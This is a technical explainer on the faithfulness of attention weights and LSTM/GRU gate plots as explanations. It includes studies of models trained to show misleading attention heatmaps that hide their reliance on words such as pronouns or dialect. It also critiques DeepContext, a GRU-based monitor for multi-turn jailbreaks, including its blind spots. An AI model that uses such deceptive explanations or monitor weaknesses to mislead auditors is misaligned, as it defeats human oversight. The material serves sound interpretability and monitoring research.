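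Random shuffling is more informative because the new weights aren't chosen to preserve the output. If the threat and the apology exchange weights in this example, the score becomes −0.43 and the label changes. If most random shuffles of a model's attention weights barely change the output, its particular weights can't be contributing much to the prediction.

### Erasing weights until the decision flips

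Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test of attention. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states by their effect on the final layer, not how the hidden states relate to words. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted the ratings of reviews, with five or ten possible labels. Some were hierarchical attention networks, described in the previous section. For these, they tested the attention over sentences, which is the closest thing in this debate to attention over turns.

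Erasing a hidden state meant setting its weight to zero and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1. In the running example, erasing the threat leaves weights of 0.27 on the neutral remark and 0.73 on the apology. Without the rescaling, the pooled vector would be smaller than any the final layer received in training.

In the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, erasing the sentence with the highest weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of test cases across the four datasets, neither erasure changed the label. In only 8% to 12%, erasing the highest-weight sentence changed the label and erasing the random one did not. This is probably partly because the texts are redundant. A question about sport, for example, may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic, so removing one leaves the others. An unchanged label therefore doesn't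 prove that the erased sentence was unimportant.

Serrano and Smith erased states one after another, from the highest attention weight down, until the decision changed. They repeated this with a random ranking, a ranking by gradient, and a ranking by gradient multiplied by weight. A good ranking should put the states that matter first, so that the decision changes after few erasures. Redundancy among the states affects all the rankings alike, so comparing them is fairer than judging one ranking by its number of erasures alone.

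The attention ranking often flipped decisions with fewer removals than the random ranking, but it frequently needed more than the gradient ranking. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking gave a smaller decision-flipping set than attention for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts for which the gradient ranking gave the smaller set outnumbered those for which attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. Many decisions also flipped very late. In some models that attended directly to hundreds of words, the decision did not change until nearly all of those words had been removed, including every word a reader of the heatmap would have noticed.

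The type of encoder made a large difference. With a convolutional encoder, which mixes each word only with its two neighbours on either side, the decisions of models with attention over words flipped much sooner than with a recurrent encoder. With no encoder, they flipped sooner still, and attention generally ranked the words about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith suggest that a recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from a few informative words across many hidden states. They conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance. This seems a fair summary of their results, and it is milder than the claim in the title *Attention is not Explanation*.

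### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept Jain and Wallace's correlation results but reject the conclusion they drew from the altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace disconnected the weights from those parameters and chose new weights separately for each text, so they never showed that a single model could produce all the adversarial heatmaps. An average IMDB review has 179 words, and a binary classifier reduces their states to one number, so, unsurprisingly, some other combination of the states gives the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that a heatmap offers *an* explanation, and that a second explanation doesn't show that the first is false.

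Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, all with LSTMs on binary classification. In the first, they trained the LSTM with equal attention weights instead of learned ones. Its F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, from 0.938 to 0.899 on a task about types of anemia and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB. On short film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and on two news datasets, it fell by less than 0.01. They dropped the news datasets, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This was sensible, but they thereby conceded that attention does not explain the models trained on those datasets, even though the heatmaps from those models look just as informative as any others.

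"Attention is not not Explanation" also reports training the same model eight times from different random starting points to measure how much attention weights vary without adversarial training. The weights were fairly stable on SST but varied widely for patients without diabetes, which makes the adversarial weights for those patients look less remarkable. Still, even if each heatmap is faithful to its own model, a hospital that retrained its classifier for the same task on the same data could get a different heatmap for the same patient.

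The third test transferred the weights to a simpler network, which encodes each word separately. Wiegreffe and Pinter forced this network to combine the words using weights from the LSTM, in training as well as in testing, and compared the result with other sources of weights:

| Weights used by the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
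| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from an adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple network performed better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. So the LSTM's weights pick out words that are useful for the task. But weights can help another network without faithfully explaining how the LSTM makes its predictions. The LSTM computes its weights after reading the whole text, so they may also carry information about context that the simple network could not have computed alone.

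The last row of the table comes from the fourth test. Here Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second LSTM to reproduce the first one's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. The training loss for each text was

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b),

where a is the adversary and b the original model. TVD, the total variation distance, measures the difference between their predictions, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the difference between their weights. A larger λ puts more emphasis on different weights. Since one set of parameters has to work for every text, the adversary has far less freedom than the search by Jain and Wallace.

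Such adversaries exist. On IMDB, one reached an average divergence of 0.405 with an F1 score of 0.906, and another, trained with a larger λ, reached 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, with a score of 0.905. On the diabetes task, a divergence of 0.409 did not lower the F1 score, but at 0.646 the score fell to 0.690. For a given change in the weights, the trained adversaries' predictions differed more from the originals than those in the text-by-text search did, so the weights are harder to change without much change in the predictions than that search had suggested.

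Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that the simple network usually performed poorly with the adversaries' weights, and infer that ordinary training finds something meaningful that an adversary loses. But on IMDB, an adversarial LSTM still scored 0.905, even though its weights lowered the simple network's score to 0.700, well below that network's score with equal weights. The adversary's hidden states evidently contained enough information to make up for bad weights, and anyone who used its heatmap to find out which words it relied on would probably have been misled.

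Tutek and Šnajder repeated the adversarial training but were reluctant to draw conclusions from it. An adversary trained to copy another model's predictions must also copy its mistakes, which may push it towards the same patterns in the data and so similar attention weights. This constraint could therefore explain a failure to find an adversary with very different attention weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply shows that attention weights are not arbitrary, and that altering them separately for each text proves less than Jain and Wallace claimed. It does not affect whether attention provides plausible explanations, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. They concede most of the point about faithfulness. They confirm that adversarial weights exist for some tasks, and they say this should worry researchers who want attention to give the one true account of how a model connects input to output.

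### Why shuffled weights often change so little

The dispute did not explain why a model's predictions would depend so little on the attention weights it learns. Mohankumar and colleagues traced this to similarity among the hidden states. When the vectors being averaged are alike, their weighted average is nearly the same whatever the weights.

They measured the similarity of a set of vectors by its *conicity*, which is the average cosine between each vector and the mean of the set:

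conicity(h₁, …, hₙ) = (1/n) · [cos(h₁, h̄) + … + cos(hₙ, h̄)],

where h̄ is the mean vector. A value of 1 means that all the vectors point the same way. Across their datasets, the hidden states of ordinary LSTMs had average conicities between 0.43 and 0.77, while vectors with random directions had values between 0.02 and 0.30. In several datasets, shuffling the attention weights over these similar states made little difference to the output.

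These figures don't apply directly to short conversations. The conicity of n mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length is 1/√n, which is about 0.02 for a hospital note of 1,858 words but 0.58 for a conversation of three turns. A conicity of 0.6 would therefore indicate strong similarity in the note but almost none in the conversation. A developer applying the test to turns needs a baseline for conversations of the same length.

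One would expect hidden states to be similar when they all summarise much the same text. Mohankumar and colleagues think this may also explain why their LSTMs gave so much attention to punctuation. On Yelp reviews, punctuation marks made up 11.0% of the tokens and received 28.6% of the attention. The hidden state at a full stop may contain all the information the network has gathered from the preceding sentence, even though the full stop itself is a poor explanation of a favourable review.

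### Shuffled weights and shuffled turns

Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights over a fixed text, leaving the hidden states and the order of the words that produced them unchanged. Shuffling the turns of a conversation instead gives the model a new input, from which it computes new states and weights. The first experiment tests whether the output depends on how the weights are distributed over the states, and the second tests whether it depends on the order of the input. Two models of the threat and the apology show that the two experiments can give opposite results.

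The first model encodes each turn separately, as before. Its final layer scores the neutral remark 0, the threat +1 and the apology −1, and the model predicts "unresolved" if the weighted average of these scores is positive.

The second has a bidirectional recurrent encoder, so each hidden state reflects the whole conversation. For N,T,A, suppose the final layer scores the three states −0.8, −0.9 and −1.0, because each of them already contains the information that an apology followed the threat. For N,A,T, it scores them +0.8, +0.9 and +1.0. Let both models give the neutral remark, the threat and the apology weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24 wherever they occur:

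| Experiment | Separate encoding | Bidirectional encoder |
|---|---|---|
| N, T, A as it stands | 0.43, unresolved | −0.92, resolved |
| N, T, A with the weights of T and A exchanged | −0.43, resolved | −0.96, resolved |
| N, A, T, with T and A themselves exchanged | 0.43, unresolved | +0.96, unresolved |

The first model changes its label when T and A exchange weights, but it is order-invariant and gets N,T,A wrong. The second model gets both conversations right, and its label depends entirely on the order of the turns. But redistributing its weights cannot change that label, because a weighted average of −0.8, −0.9 and −1.0 always lies between −1.0 and −0.8. A model can therefore fail Jain and Wallace's test completely because it has encoded the order of the turns in every state. A large effect from shuffling the weights is also not evidence that order matters.

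The other classification experiments in the debate don't measure reliance on order either. Serrano and Smith erased states that the encoder had already computed from the text in its usual order, and Wiegreffe and Pinter varied the source of the weights but not the order of the words. Even if attention had proved perfectly faithful or completely useless, neither study would have shown whether a reordered text would get a different label.

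Some of the datasets would also have been poorly suited to detecting an effect of order. The simple network that learned its own weights is order-invariant, yet it scored 0.888 on IMDB and 0.817 on SST, compared with 0.902 and 0.831 for the LSTM. Most of what those tasks require can be learned from the words alone. In the experiments of Mohankumar and colleagues, a similar network correctly answered only 42.0% of the simplest type of question about where a person is, whereas an LSTM correctly answered 99.1%. These questions require the model to connect names with places, so context clearly matters, but the difference in scores doesn't separate the effect of order from that of other kinds of context.

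### Weights trained to mislead

Wiegreffe and Pinter pushed attention away from another model's weights. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, pushed it away from particular words, such as "he" and "she", while leaving the model free to use them. If M is the total weight on the forbidden words, they added the penalty

R = −λ · log(1 − M)

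to the ordinary training loss. The penalty is zero when the forbidden words get no attention and grows without limit as M approaches 1.

In one task, the correct answer depended only on the pronouns in a biography. A simple model with attention over separately encoded words was 66.8% accurate without the pronouns and 100% accurate with them, and it gave them 99.2% of its attention. After training with the penalty on attention to the pronouns, they received 0.8% of the attention, but accuracy was still 99.2%. The model was still using the pronouns, although a heatmap of its attention would have shown almost no weight on them.

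A word contributes its vector multiplied by its attention weight to the pooled vector, so a model can give a word little weight and still rely on it if the word's vector is large. Pruthi and colleagues found that models which could not pass information to neighbouring words tended to enlarge the vectors of forbidden words. In the running example, the threat contributes 0.67 × 1. With a weight of 0.01 and a vector 67 times as long, it would contribute the same amount but would nearly disappear from the heatmap.

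Recurrent models can more easily use a word while giving it little attention, because they can pass its information to the states of words they are permitted to attend to. Pruthi and colleagues deliberately made gender informative in a task of distinguishing surgeons from other physicians. A bidirectional LSTM reduced its attention to gender words from 50.3% to 0.08% with no loss of accuracy. But the LSTM's accuracy dropped from 76.9% to 60.6% when all the useful information was in a film-review sentence and the model had to attend to an irrelevant sentence.

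Pruthi and colleagues also showed heatmaps to people, who came to believe that the manipulated models ignored gender. This matters more to an auditor than whether ordinary training produces such weights. A company could train a conversation monitor to rely on a customer's dialect but display attention only on threats, and inspecting the weights would not reveal the reliance on dialect. An auditor who can run the model would do better to change the dialect and check whether the label changes.

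### Attempts to make the weights more faithful

If similar hidden states are the problem, one remedy is to train the model to make them less similar. Mohankumar and colleagues tried two ways to do this. Their Orthogonal LSTM subtracts from each new state the part that points in the same direction as the mean of the earlier states. Their Diversity LSTM adds a penalty for high conicity to the training loss.

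The Diversity LSTM lowered conicity by 71% to 93%, and its accuracy stayed within about 8% (relative) of the ordinary LSTM's. Shuffling the attention weights now changed the output substantially, and in many datasets fewer of the highest-weighted states had to be erased to flip a decision. Attention to punctuation on Yelp fell from 28.6% to 3.1%. Human judges preferred the Diversity LSTM's heatmaps in 72.3% of the Yelp examples and 62.2% of the sentence-inference examples, though such preferences measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

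These changes make the weights matter more to the final layer. However, the weights explain only the new model, not an ordinary LSTM already in use. Diverse states can still contain information about earlier words, so a high weight on one of them remains ambiguous in the way described in the previous section.

Tutek and Šnajder addressed that ambiguity more directly. They argue that training a network only to classify whole texts gives it no reason to keep each hidden state close to its own word. They tried several changes:

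- Attach the word's original vector to the hidden state, or add the two together.
- Penalise the squared distance between the hidden state and the word's vector.
- Hide some of the words during training (about 15%) and make the network predict them from the surrounding text, in addition to its main task.

They conclude that such measures make attention a more credible explanation. They also see fragile predictions as a good sign, because a model whose output changes when its attention weights change allows fewer alternative heatmaps. However, they use an unusual standard of faithfulness, based on the words a human reader would judge relevant to the task. This brings back the human judgement that Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to exclude.

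The distance penalty discourages hidden states from encoding word order, because a word's vector contains no information about what came before it. If the penalty succeeded completely, each hidden state would equal its word's vector. The heatmap would then refer unambiguously to individual words, but the classifier would be order-invariant. Attaching the original vector to the hidden state avoids this, but the recurrent half of the combined state remains as hard to interpret as before. At least in this family of models, when a weight refers clearly to one turn, the weighted vector contains little information about the turn's place in the sequence.

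### A speech classifier from 2026

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) returned to the issue in *SpikCTU* with a classifier of spoken commands. The classifier is a spiking network, whose units communicate largely through on-off pulses. It encodes a recording once, as a series of time bins, then uses attention to read the encoding in several steps, updating its prediction at each one. On a dataset with 35 possible commands, it takes eight steps and correctly classifies 81.74% of 20,382 test recordings.

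Li and colleagues tested whether a shift of attention during repeated reading means that the model has picked up information it had missed. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the attention weights at consecutive steps. The average was 0.0234 for recordings that the model classified correctly throughout, 0.0259 for those it corrected, and 0.0260 for those it classified correctly at first and then got wrong. Attention shifted slightly more when the prediction changed, and by almost the same amount whether the change was a correction or a mistake.

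They also compared the size of each movement of attention with the change in the decision margin, which is the score of the correct command minus the highest score among the others. The correlation was ρ = 0.0728, or about half a percent of the variance, so a viewer who saw attention jump to a new part of the recording could infer almost nothing about whether the prediction was getting better. The movements may still have affected the prediction, because large movements that raised the margin and large movements that lowered it would cancel out in the correlation. Comparing movement with the absolute size of the margin change would test influence more directly.

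Citing the papers from 2019, Li and colleagues did not rely on the weights alone and used occlusion as a check. They masked parts of the input and ran the model again:

| Part of the recording masked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.74% |
| 10% with the most attention at the first step | 63.29% |
| 10% with the most attention at the last step | 64.09% |
| Random 10% | 77.19% |
| 10% with the least attention at the last step | 81.16% |

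Masking the regions with high attention reduced accuracy about four times as much as masking random bins, so these regions matter to the model. But the regions chosen at the first step were at least as good as those chosen at the last, so the later steps did not find better ones. Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion and suggest that the later steps reweight evidence that was already informative.

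The random control is fairly easy to beat. A recording of a single word may include quiet stretches, and random bins will sometimes fall on them, so an attention pattern that only separated speech from silence could do well in this comparison. Masking other bins that contain as much sound as the high-attention bins would test whether attention identifies the decisive parts of the word.

Occlusion is still a better check than the movement of the weights, because it changes the input and measures the effect on the decision. But like any deletion, it does not isolate the effect of order. In a separate ablation, Li and colleagues trained the model without the convolutions that combine nearby and more distant time bins in its memory. Accuracy fell by 2.75 points to 78.99%, but this drop also reflects the loss of local context.

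## What recurrent gates do and what their patterns can show

Many of the problems with attention weights came from recurrent encoders, which mix the turns before attention pooling. Gates control that mixing, which an attention heatmap doesn't show. A plot of gate values doesn't fully show it either, because a gate value is a multiplier and its effect depends on what the network multiplies by it.

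### The gate equations

An LSTM (long short-term memory) network carries two vectors from one turn to the next: a cell state c, which is its long-term store, and the hidden state h, which later layers receive. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, give the usual equations, where xₜ is the vector of the current turn:

- Forget gate: fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + V_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f)
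- Input gate: iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + V_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i)
- Output gate: oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + V_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o)
- Candidate content: c̃ₜ = tanh(W_c xₜ + V_c hₜ₋₁ + b_c)
- Cell state: cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ
- Hidden state: hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state remains, the input gate sets how much new content enters, and the output gate sets how much of the cell state passes to the rest of the network. Each gate is a vector with a separate value for each dimension of the cell.

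The GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a simpler design with one state and two gates. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, use it to monitor conversations for jailbreaks, in this form:

- Update gate: zₜ = σ(W_z eₜ + U_z hₜ₋₁ + b_z)
- Reset gate: rₜ = σ(W_r eₜ + U_r hₜ₋₁ + b_r)
- Candidate state: h̃ₜ = tanh(W eₜ + U(rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + b)
- Hidden state: hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ

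Here eₜ is the vector of the current turn. The reset gate sets how much of the old state goes into the candidate, and the update gate sets how far the state moves towards that candidate. Some papers swap the weights on the two terms in the last line. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*, multiply the old state by z and the candidate by 1 − z. With an update gate of 0.9, the network in *DeepContext* replaces most of its state, while the network in the paper by Hupkes and colleagues keeps most of it, so readers need the equation to interpret a gate plot.

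### How fast an early turn fades

Substituting the LSTM's cell equation into itself shows what happens to an early turn. After three turns, starting from an empty cell,

c₃ = f₃ ⊙ f₂ ⊙ i₁ ⊙ c̃₁ + f₃ ⊙ i₂ ⊙ c̃₂ + i₃ ⊙ c̃₃.

The first turn's content passes through its own input gate and then through both later forget gates. As Murdoch and Szlam show, the same holds for any length: the product of all later forget gates multiplies what a turn wrote. If every forget gate has the same value, the share that survives depends only on how many turns follow:

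| Forget gate | 1 later turn | 3 later turns | 6 later turns | 10 later turns | 20 later turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

A forget gate below 1 produces recency weighting because it shrinks what the cell already holds at each turn. If the gate stays at 0.9, the contribution of a threat in the first of seven turns falls to about half its original size by the end. At 0.5, it falls to less than 2%.

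*Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum* (Levy, Lee and colleagues, 2018) treats the product of a turn's input gate and all later forget gates as a kind of attention weight. Unlike attention weights, these weights differ between dimensions, need not sum to 1, and can only fall as more turns arrive. The last property favours nearby words, as Levy and colleagues point out, but it doesn't guarantee that later turns outweigh earlier ones. For example, if every forget gate is 0.9 and the input gates for three turns are 1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first turn has a weight of 0.81 and the last has a weight of 0.1.

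The product covers only the direct path through the cell. In a full LSTM, the hidden state also feeds into the next candidate, so the network can write old information back into the cell after the forget gate has removed it. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the parameters of such a network by hand. Its forget gate clears the whole cell at every step, but the network writes a summary of the past back each time and perfectly detects whether one letter comes somewhere before another. From the table, one would wrongly predict that nothing survives.

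Levy and colleagues tested how much language models need this second path by removing the hidden state from the candidate and retraining. On a standard language-modelling benchmark, perplexity (lower is better) fell from 83.9 to 80.5. It was 83.3 when the gates also received only the current word, and 140.9 without any gates. In translation, the ordinary LSTM scored 38.19 (higher is better), and the same three changes gave scores of 37.84, 36.98 and 26.52. Models that rely mainly on the direct path can apparently do these tasks about as well as an ordinary LSTM. The results do not show that an ordinary LSTM also relies mainly on that path, since Levy and colleagues trained each simplified model afresh.

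### A flat gate and a label that flips

A model can respond to order even if its gates never vary, as a GRU with a single number as its state shows. Suppose the state starts at 0, the update gate is 0.2 at every turn, and the reset gate is always 0, so the candidate depends only on the current turn. The candidate is 0 for the neutral remark N, +1 for the threat T and −1 for the apology A (rounded, because tanh never quite reaches 1). The classifier outputs "unresolved" if the final state is positive.

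| Order of the turns | State after turn 1 | State after turn 2 | State after turn 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, T, A | 0 | +0.20 | −0.04 | resolved |
| N, A, T | 0 | −0.20 | +0.04 | unresolved |

At each step the network multiplies the old state by 0.8 and adds 0.2 times the candidate. Both labels are correct and differ only because of the order, but the gate plots for the two conversations are the same flat lines. With any constant update gate z strictly between 0 and 1, the final states are −z² and +z², so changing the order always flips the label.

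Like the earlier attention model with position weights, this GRU gets the other four orderings right just by giving later turns more weight. It adds up the signed turns, with weights of 0.128, 0.16 and 0.20 for the three positions. In A,A,T, two apologies for earlier matters outweigh the threat that follows, so the final state is −0.088 and the model outputs "resolved" although nobody has apologised for the threat.

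Hao also built a network that solves the same task by counting, with its gates held at almost exactly 1. Its forget gates stay at about 1 throughout, while those of the network that always clears its cell stay at about 0, yet both networks detect the order of the letters without error. An observer could not tell from either pattern that the network was detecting order, or how it did so.

### A striking gate pattern without order

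In the next example, an LSTM's cell is a single number, and its forget and output gates are always 1. Its input gate and content depend only on the current turn. The input gate is 0.05 for the neutral remark, 0.95 for the threat and 0.60 for the apology. The content is again 0, +1 and −1, respectively.

The final cell state is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 for every ordering of N, T and A, because the network only adds three numbers. It therefore outputs "unresolved" every time and gets half of the cases wrong. A plot of the cell state for N,T,A starts near zero, jumps at the threat and falls part of the way back at the apology, which could easily be misread as showing that the model takes into account that the apology followed the threat. Shuffling the conversation moves the gate values along with their turns, just as it moved the attention weights of separately encoded turns.

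In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) see an advantage in a cell that forgets nothing and has no input gate. Such a cell treats every position alike, so the first word of a sentence can matter as much as the last. They also propose an LSTM without gates, in which each time step adds a positive amount to the cell, and say that it can still solve sequential problems because different cells can specialise on different time steps. That may be true if later layers use the outputs at every step, or if the inputs contain position information. But if a classifier uses only the final output and its inputs contain no position information, its output depends on a plain sum, so the model is order-invariant.

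A gate can also be the mechanism by which a model uses order. Suppose the threat adds 1 to the cell and the other turns add nothing, while the apology sets the forget gate to 0.1 and the other turns leave it at 1. The cell ends at 0.1 for N,T,A, because the apology erases most of what the threat added, and at 1 for N,A,T. A threshold of 0.5 then gives the right label for all six orderings and for A,A,T.

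In this model, a dip in the forget gate does mean "erase", but the dip accompanies the apology in both orders, and in N,A,T it erases nothing because the cell is still empty. To tell whether a dip erased anything, a reader needs the contents of the cell as well as the gate plot. The plot also wouldn't show whether the gate responds to apologies for the threat or to any sentence containing "sorry".

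### What gate plots leave out

If we ignore the tanh in the last LSTM equation, and any influence through later candidates and gates, the contribution of turn j to a label's score through one dimension of the cell is a product of five factors:

w · o_T · (f_{j+1} · … · f_T) · i_j · c̃_j,

where T is the last turn and w is the weight that the final layer gives to that dimension. A complete gate plot shows the output, forget and input gates. It omits the content c̃ and the output weight w, which are the only factors that can be negative. So the plot can't show whether a turn pushed the score up or down.

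It also can't show whether a turn's effects cancel. In the following example the cell has two dimensions, and the forget and output gates are all 1:

| Turn and dimension | Input gate | Content written | Output weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat, dimension 1 | 0.9 | +0.8 | +1 | +0.72 |
| Threat, dimension 2 | 0.9 | +0.8 | −1 | −0.72 |
| Apology, dimension 1 | 0.2 | −0.9 | +1 | −0.18 |
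| Apology, dimension 2 | 0.2 | +0.9 | −1 | −0.18 |

The threat has an average input gate of 0.9 but contributes nothing to the score, while the apology has an average of 0.2 and contributes the entire score of −0.36. A plot of the averages would therefore lead a reader to pick the threat as the turn that determined the score. Plotting every dimension separately would not help, because both input gates are open for the threat and the output weights cancel their contributions.

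The output also depends on the tanh of the cell's value, so it may hardly change even when the gates are wide open for a threat. If the cell already holds 3, another threat that adds 1 moves the tanh only from 0.995 to 0.999.

### Saturation statistics

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. Because gate values are hard to inspect one at a time, they plotted the share of time that each gate was nearly closed (below 0.1, or "left-saturated") and nearly open (above 0.9, or "right-saturated").

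Several forget gates in the LSTM were almost always right-saturated. Karpathy and colleagues describe these gates' cells as nearly perfect integrators, which remember their values for very long periods. No forget gate was consistently left-saturated, so no cell worked without memory. But in the first layer, most gates stayed between the two thresholds, which Karpathy and colleagues say they struggle to explain.

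The threshold of 0.9 is too low to identify long memory. Forget gates of 0.91 and 0.999 both count as right-saturated, but content halves in about seven steps at 0.91 and in 693 steps at 0.999. In one example, a cell keeps track of a quotation for about 230 characters. Over that distance, a forget gate of 0.999 preserves 79% of the content, while a gate of 0.91 preserves less than a billionth unless the network keeps rewriting it.

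For the GRU, they found that the first layer's reset gates were almost never above 0.9 and its update gates were rarely below 0.1, which they took to suggest that the layer barely uses its previous state. The constant-gate GRU described earlier meets both conditions, with a reset gate of 0 and an update gate of 0.2, yet it keeps 80% of its state at every step and its label depends on order. Their conclusion may be correct for that layer, but the two statistics don't establish it.

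Saturation statistics also don't record when a gate is open or closed. A gate that is open for the first half of every text and closed for the second has the same statistics as one that alternates between open and closed at every step. The statistics can suggest how long a dimension might retain information, but not which turn the information came from.

The paper's best-known results concern cells rather than gates. Karpathy and colleagues found cells that switch on inside quotation marks or count down towards the end of a line, which is good evidence that some states encode position and structure. But as Murdoch and Szlam remark, most cells were harder to interpret, and their values often don't show which inputs mattered for a particular output.

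### Testing a stated hypothesis

Hupkes and colleagues repeated the saturation plots on a GRU with only 15 hidden units, small enough to examine in detail. They trained it to evaluate bracketed sums such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), one symbol at a time. Some update gates kept old information much of the time, and a few did so more often in longer expressions. Hupkes and colleagues consider such plots hard to interpret and treat them as hints about what to test.

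They then described two ways the network might do the calculation. A recursive strategy computes the value of each bracket separately and stores the unfinished results. A cumulative strategy keeps a running total and tracks whether to add or subtract the next number. After the 3 in the example, the recursive strategy holds −1, the value of the inner bracket. The cumulative strategy holds 6, because 5 − (2 − 3) = 6.

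To compare these hypotheses, they trained linear probes, which they call *diagnostic classifiers*, to predict each strategy's intermediate values from the GRU's hidden states. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predictions correlated with the cumulative values at 0.95 and with the recursive values at 0.52. For expressions of this length, a diagnostic classifier also predicted with 93% accuracy whether the network should be adding or subtracting. The fit was poor for expressions whose brackets nest to the right, so the network's method only approximates the cumulative strategy.

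This is much more informative than the saturation plot because each hypothesis could prove wrong at any step. A developer could apply the same method to conversations by training a linear model to predict from the states, after every turn, whether there is a threat that nobody has yet apologised for. Accurate predictions would support the claim that the states encode this relation but, as with the probe that recovered verb tense, would not show that the label depends on it.

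Two of the GRU's units changed sharply whenever the calculation switched between adding and subtracting. The final layer used one of them but gave the other a weight close to zero, a difference that the activations alone would not have shown.

Hupkes and colleagues advise extra care when applying diagnostic classifiers to gates. The network uses gate values only after multiplying them by other values, so a linear classifier may miss what the gates do. A more powerful classifier might compute a property that the network never uses.

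### DeepContext and its "relevance filter"

*DeepContext* is a current classifier that uses gates to read a conversation. A fine-tuned language encoder converts each turn into a vector, and three GRU layers, each with 2,048 dimensions, update the state. Albrethsen and colleagues describe the update gate as a "relevance filter" that determines how much of the accumulated adversarial context the model carries forward. But in their equation, the share carried forward is 1 − z, where z is the value of the update gate. A high value therefore means the model discards more of its history, so a heatmap that coloured high values as "relevant history" would reverse their meaning.

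Plotting the gates as a single curve would also require averaging, because the three layers produce 6,144 update-gate values for every turn.

Furthermore, the current turn can affect the output without passing through any gate. The final classifier receives

Rₜ = [φ(hₜ) ; eₜ],

which joins a transformed version of the GRU's state to the vector of the current turn. Albrethsen and colleagues added this shortcut so that the monitor would catch blatant attacks at once. If every update gate were 0 at the last turn, the GRU would ignore that turn completely, but the turn could still trigger the alarm through eₜ. A plot of the gates would suggest that the model had disregarded the very turn that decided the label.

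The monitor reached an F1 score of 0.84 on 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 benign conversations, compared with 0.67 for the best competing system. Albrethsen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the recurrent state, which they say captures gradual changes of intent. But they report no gate values, no results without the GRU and no test with shuffled turns. The competing systems also have different encoders and training data, and Albrethsen and colleagues trained the monitor on other conversations from some of the same sources as the test set. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the gates or the use of order led to the higher score.

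Conversation length could account for part of the result, since the jailbreaks have a median of seven turns and the benign conversations a median of four. In the sample transcripts, the monitor blocks a conversation as soon as one turn's score is high enough. A monitor that flagged each turn independently at random, with 5% probability, would flag 19% of four-turn conversations and 30% of seven-turn ones. A recurrent state can also count turns, so the classifier could use length directly.

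The transcripts contain some evidence that history affects the risk score. In one, the user asks "Who do you think I am?" and the score reaches 0.541, enough for a block. That question is harmless by itself, so the score probably reflects the earlier turns, in which the user asked who could authorise changes to the assistant. In the other transcript, the score stays below 0.15 for five turns, rises to 0.42, and then jumps to 0.86 when the user asks for mixing ratios of fertilizer and metal powder. That request might have scored highly without the earlier turns. Running the monitor on each of these turns alone would show whether the earlier turns raised the scores, but not whether their order mattered.

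Another comparison in the paper suggests that much of the useful evidence is recent. Four language models used as alternative monitors did at least as well with only the last five turns as with the whole conversation, and one improved from 0.42 to 0.51. Albrethsen and colleagues conclude that long harmless openings distract these models, which is plausible. But the result also means that a GRU that forgot everything older than five turns might do almost as well on this test.

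### Attribution methods for LSTMs

Unlike gate plots, attribution methods try to estimate each turn's or word's share of the output, usually with a sign. Murdoch and Szlam derived two such scores from the LSTM equations. The simpler one measures how much the cell changed when the network read a word. The other also multiplies by the later forget gates to reflect how much of that change remained at the end.

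To check the scores, they extracted consistently high-scoring phrases of one to five words and used them as rules for classifying other texts. On Yelp reviews, which average 160 words, the rules were 86.5% accurate with the forget gates and 81.2% without them. On the much shorter sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, they were 76.2% accurate with the gates and 77.4% without them. This is expected from the table of fading influence, because a short sentence has few later gates to take into account. The LSTMs themselves were 95.3% accurate on Yelp and 87.3% on the Treebank.

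The rules give each text the label of the highest-ranked phrase it contains, wherever that phrase occurs. They therefore depend on word order within a phrase but not on the order of the phrases. They can show that the scores find influential phrases, but not whether the LSTM used the sequence of events in a review.

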